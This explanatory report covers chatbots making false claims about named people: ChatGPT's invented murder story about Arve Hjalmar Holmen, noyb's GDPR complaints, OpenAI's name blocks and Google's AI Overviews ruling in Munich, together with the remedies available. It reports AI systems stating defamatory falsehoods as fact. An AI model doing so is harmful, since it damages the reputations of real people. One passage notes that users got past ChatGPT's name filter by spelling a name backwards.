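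The repair also requires the model's internal states to differ between true and false answers, since otherwise no reward could teach it to abstain selectively. The PopQA results therefore add to the evidence from probes that models have some internal signal of whether their answers are correct, while the SimpleQA results suggest that in small models this signal is weak for obscure facts. The signal needn't amount to belief. Kalai and colleagues write of the test-taker's "beliefs", but they mean only a set of probabilities over which answers the grader will accept, a much lower standard for belief than Herrmann and Levinstein's.

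Changing the rewards helps least with errors a model makes confidently. If its training text consistently misspelled Coppola's name, or if its information about Stern's marriage was nine years out of date, it could be 95% sure of a false answer and give it at any confidence threshold up to 95%. More training with the same rewards would help only if the questions happened to expose that kind of error. Otherwise someone still has to change what the model has stored or give it a better source, the two repairs that Hicks and colleagues dismissed.

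## Correcting a false statement about a named person

Naming the wrong husband for Grete Stern does little harm, but a similar guess about a living person can be a false accusation of a crime. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to murder a third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison.

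noyb (2025), a privacy organisation in Vienna, filed a complaint against OpenAI on his behalf. It points out that the story contained true details. Holmen does have three sons and does come from Trondheim, where ChatGPT set the murders, and the age gap between the boys was close to the real one. According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, Holmen took this as a sign that the chatbot had some accurate information about him. It may have, though a Norwegian name makes a Norwegian city a likely guess, and many brothers are about three years apart.

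The model probably didn't copy the accusation from its training text, so there may be no false sentence that OpenAI could find and correct. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* mentions a similar case in which a chatbot mixed up a former court reporter with the cases he had covered and presented him as a criminal, which could have happened even if all the articles were accurate.

### What data protection law requires

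Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to ensure that inaccurate data "are erased or rectified without delay". Article 16 gives people the right to have false data about them corrected, and Article 15 lets them ask what data a company holds about them and where it came from. According to TechCrunch, breaches can cost a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

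These rules suit a customer database, where a clerk can look up a person's record and change one field, but a language model has no such record. It is also unclear whether an invented story counts as personal data. The legal analysis *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026) argues that this depends on whether the output appears factual or fictional. Holmen has a strong case by that test, because the reply gave his full name and read like a news report.

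### What OpenAI said it could do

noyb had already complained about a much smaller error in April 2024. ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure, who confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was Max Schrems, noyb's founder. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date. It could block answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking all information about him.

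OpenAI described another limit in a separate case, in which someone asked for all the personal data used to train its models. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), OpenAI replied that its training text has no index by person. It can search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this won't find every passage about someone. It also promised to filter the requester's verified data out of future training runs.

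Such filtering affects only later models. It would be an odd remedy for Holmen because it would remove true statements about him, while the false one probably wasn't in the training data. It might still help, because models seem most prone to invent details about names they only partly recognise, and a model trained without his name might be more likely to respond that it has no information about him.

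People can now ask OpenAI to stop certain personal information, including inaccurate information, from appearing in ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes this as a removal request, also known as an "erasure" or "objection" request. This sounds more selective than what OpenAI told Schrems in 2024, but removing a wrong birthday does not supply the correct one.

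Neither complaint has led to a published decision. noyb filed Holmen's complaint in Norway and argued that OpenAI's Dublin office was too minor for Ireland to lead the case, but the Irish commission became the lead authority. In November 2026, noyb still listed the case as pending, with no updates since June 2025. The Schrems complaint also moved from Austria to Ireland, and noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* listed it as pending in late 2025.

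### Blocking a name

Around the start of December 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT couldn't write "David Mayer". They soon found five more names with the same problem: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. 404 Media reported that typing one of the names anywhere in a prompt produced an error message and ended the chat. Asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left also failed, even though the prompt didn't contain the name itself.

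A hard-coded filter made ChatGPT stop responding when certain names came up, according to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024). Willison (2024), in *3rd December 2024*, noted that the filter affected only the consumer ChatGPT apps. Developers using OpenAI's programming interface could still get the names, and presumably any false statements about those people.

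Hood's case shows why a company might block a name. Hood, an Australian mayor who had exposed a bribery scandal, threatened to sue in 2023 after ChatGPT claimed he had gone to prison for bribery. OpenAI eventually agreed to filter out the falsehood, TechSpot reports. A reader of Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* had noticed about a month after the threat that Hood's name broke the chatbot. Scorza said he had filed a right-to-be-forgotten request, according to ZME Science. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and that name soon worked again.

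The block stopped ChatGPT from naming Brian Hood as a criminal, but also from naming him as the whistleblower, which is what he would want people to learn. It also stopped ChatGPT from naming anyone else called Brian Hood. Someone who asked whether "the mayor who used to work for the banknote company" went to prison might still get the false answer, as long as neither the user nor ChatGPT used his name.

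### Filtering one statement

A narrower filter would let the name through and stop only the false claim. Suppose a program checks each draft, rejects any that contains the false answer *b*, and has the model draw again. The probability of any other answer *a* becomes

*p*′(*a*) = *p*(*a*) / (1 − *p*(*b*))

In the table at the start of this report, rejecting "Walter" would raise "Horacio" from 0.50 to 0.71, but also "Ernst" from 0.15 to 0.21 and "Otto" from 0.05 to 0.07. The filter makes every remaining answer more likely, whether true or false. If a model picks Schrems's birthday at random from 365 dates, rejecting one wrong date improves its chance of being right from 1 in 365 to 1 in 364.

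A filter could instead block every date of birth ChatGPT gives for Schrems, including the correct one.

For Holmen, the filter would have to recognise an accusation in any wording, so it would probably need another language model to check the drafts. If it rejected every sentence that linked his name with murder, it would also reject "ChatGPT falsely accused Arve Hjalmar Holmen of murder", which is now the best-known fact about him. A looser filter would let that sentence through but might miss a new version of the story in which he killed a neighbour.

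### Adding search and replacing the model

By the time noyb filed Holmen's complaint, ChatGPT had stopped repeating the story. OpenAI told the BBC that the case concerned an earlier version. Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* reports that the same question produced a good answer for someone with namesakes. The reply was neutral and mentioned people called Arve Holmen with businesses in Norway, with a note that it was unclear whether they were the same person.

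noyb credits web search for the improvement, but OpenAI had released a new model as well. To separate the two, someone would have to put the question to the new model with search switched off. If the story came back, search would be masking a fault that was still there.

A few replies without the false statement are also weak evidence that it has been corrected. If the statement appears in 5% of conversations, ten retests will all be clean about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Ruling out a 5% rate with 95% confidence would take 59 clean replies, and those would cover only one wording of the question.

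Search could bring the accusation back, because looking up Holmen's name now returns dozens of articles that repeat it in order to deny it, and a model could misread one. Replacing the model changes the answers about everyone, so it might remove the false story about Holmen but introduce one about somebody else, who wouldn't know to complain.

### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

In January 2026, search led Google's AI Overviews to make false statements about a Munich publisher. AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes from search results. When someone searched for the publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, the overview began with "Yes". It linked the publisher and an affiliated company to firms they had nothing to do with, and accused both companies of luring customers into subscriptions and changing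 names to avoid being traced. A second overview accused the publisher of billing people after phone calls that never took place.

The false statement's main source was a law firm's warning about a different company. LG München I's *Endurteil v. 28.05.2026* (2026), the ruling of the Munich regional court, notes that the warning didn't mention the publishers and that none of the linked pages made the connection. The warning may have been accurate, but the model attached its contents to the wrong name.

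The publishers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't handle complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced much the same accusations.

The court granted most of the interim injunction the publishers asked for. It prohibited Google from repeating eight statements about the publisher and seven about its affiliate in overviews like these, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It treated some of the statements as untrue because Google couldn't prove them. For instance, it didn't accept online complaints from unknown reviewers as proof that customers' enquiries went unanswered. It allowed one claim, that the publishers worked with a debt collector, because they hadn't shown it was false.

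Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. The court held that the overview was Google's own statement because it drew conclusions that none of the sources contained. It also held that Google could have compared the overview with its sources. A program like the one Fan and colleagues used to check citations might well have caught this error. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, finds the theory of liability more remarkable than the falsehood.

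Google also said that machine learning had changed the text and the old version no longer appeared. Newer overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The court accepted that the old text wasn't showing, but nobody could rule out that the algorithms would produce it again, and Google hadn't signed a binding promise to pay a penalty if they did.

Google said it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling* (2026), so the ruling isn't final. The Decoder reports that in early June, in a different context, a Berlin court took the opposite view, treating AI Overviews as a form of search result for which Google has only limited liability.

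### Three outcomes that look alike

Someone who asks about Holmen and sees no accusation can't tell what the developer has done. The developer may have suppressed the statement, so that the system could still produce it but something stops it from reaching the user. They may have corrected it, so that the user gets a true answer instead. Or they may have removed its cause, so that the model no longer tends to produce it even without a filter or a search result.

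| Measure | The false statement | Reworded questions | True statements and namesakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking the name | Suppressed wherever the name appears | Can get through if nobody uses the name | Lost, for everyone with that name |
| Filtering the statement | Suppressed if the filter recognises it | Caught only if the filter understands the new wording | Mostly kept, but some true sentences about the accusation may go |
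| Adding search | Corrected if the model finds and reads a good page | Depends on what each wording retrieves | Can improve, but the model may mix up namesakes |
| Replacing the model | May disappear, with its cause, or return in another form | Can change for better or worse | Can change too, for everyone |

Suppressing a falsehood, correcting it and removing its cause can occur separately. Blocking Hood's name suppressed the falsehood without correcting it. A search result can correct an answer without changing the model's tendency to produce the falsehood. Retraining could remove that tendency without supplying the correct fact, so that the model declines to answer. For a private person like Holmen, that might be the best result, since a chatbot doesn't need information about how many children he has.

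noyb asked for more than suppression. It wants OpenAI to delete the false output and to fine-tune the model so that it "produces accurate results" about Holmen. Deleting the output is simple in one respect, because the original conversation was still stored when noyb complained, and OpenAI can erase it like any other file. Fine-tuning is harder. Knowledge editing often spoils other answers about the same person, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that editing in "Holmen is not a murderer" could make the model call him one.

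The GDPR appears to require correction or erasure, and hiding a statement is not clearly either. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025) reports noyb's concern that the false data may remain in the system even though users no longer see it. This is plausible if the model learned the falsehood from its training text. If it made the story up while answering, its weights may not contain the statement, only a tendency to continue certain names with certain kinds of story, and it is unclear what erasing that tendency would mean. Regulators have not yet settled the question in either of noyb's cases.

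The Munich injunction requires only that Google not make the statements again. Google can choose the method, so a reliable filter would be enough. A binding promise from Google could even have made the injunction unnecessary without any change to the software. The court didn't apply the GDPR, because the claimants were companies and the GDPR protects only people, but the German law it applied instead protects both.

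A developer still has these duties even though its model has no record to correct. The Decoder reports that the European data protection authorities' task force on ChatGPT rejected technical impossibility as an excuse and said that OpenAI should make it easy for people to have their data corrected or erased. A company that can neither correct a statement nor remove its cause may have to stop its chatbot from answering questions about the person concerned. OpenAI offered Schrems roughly this, and he refused.
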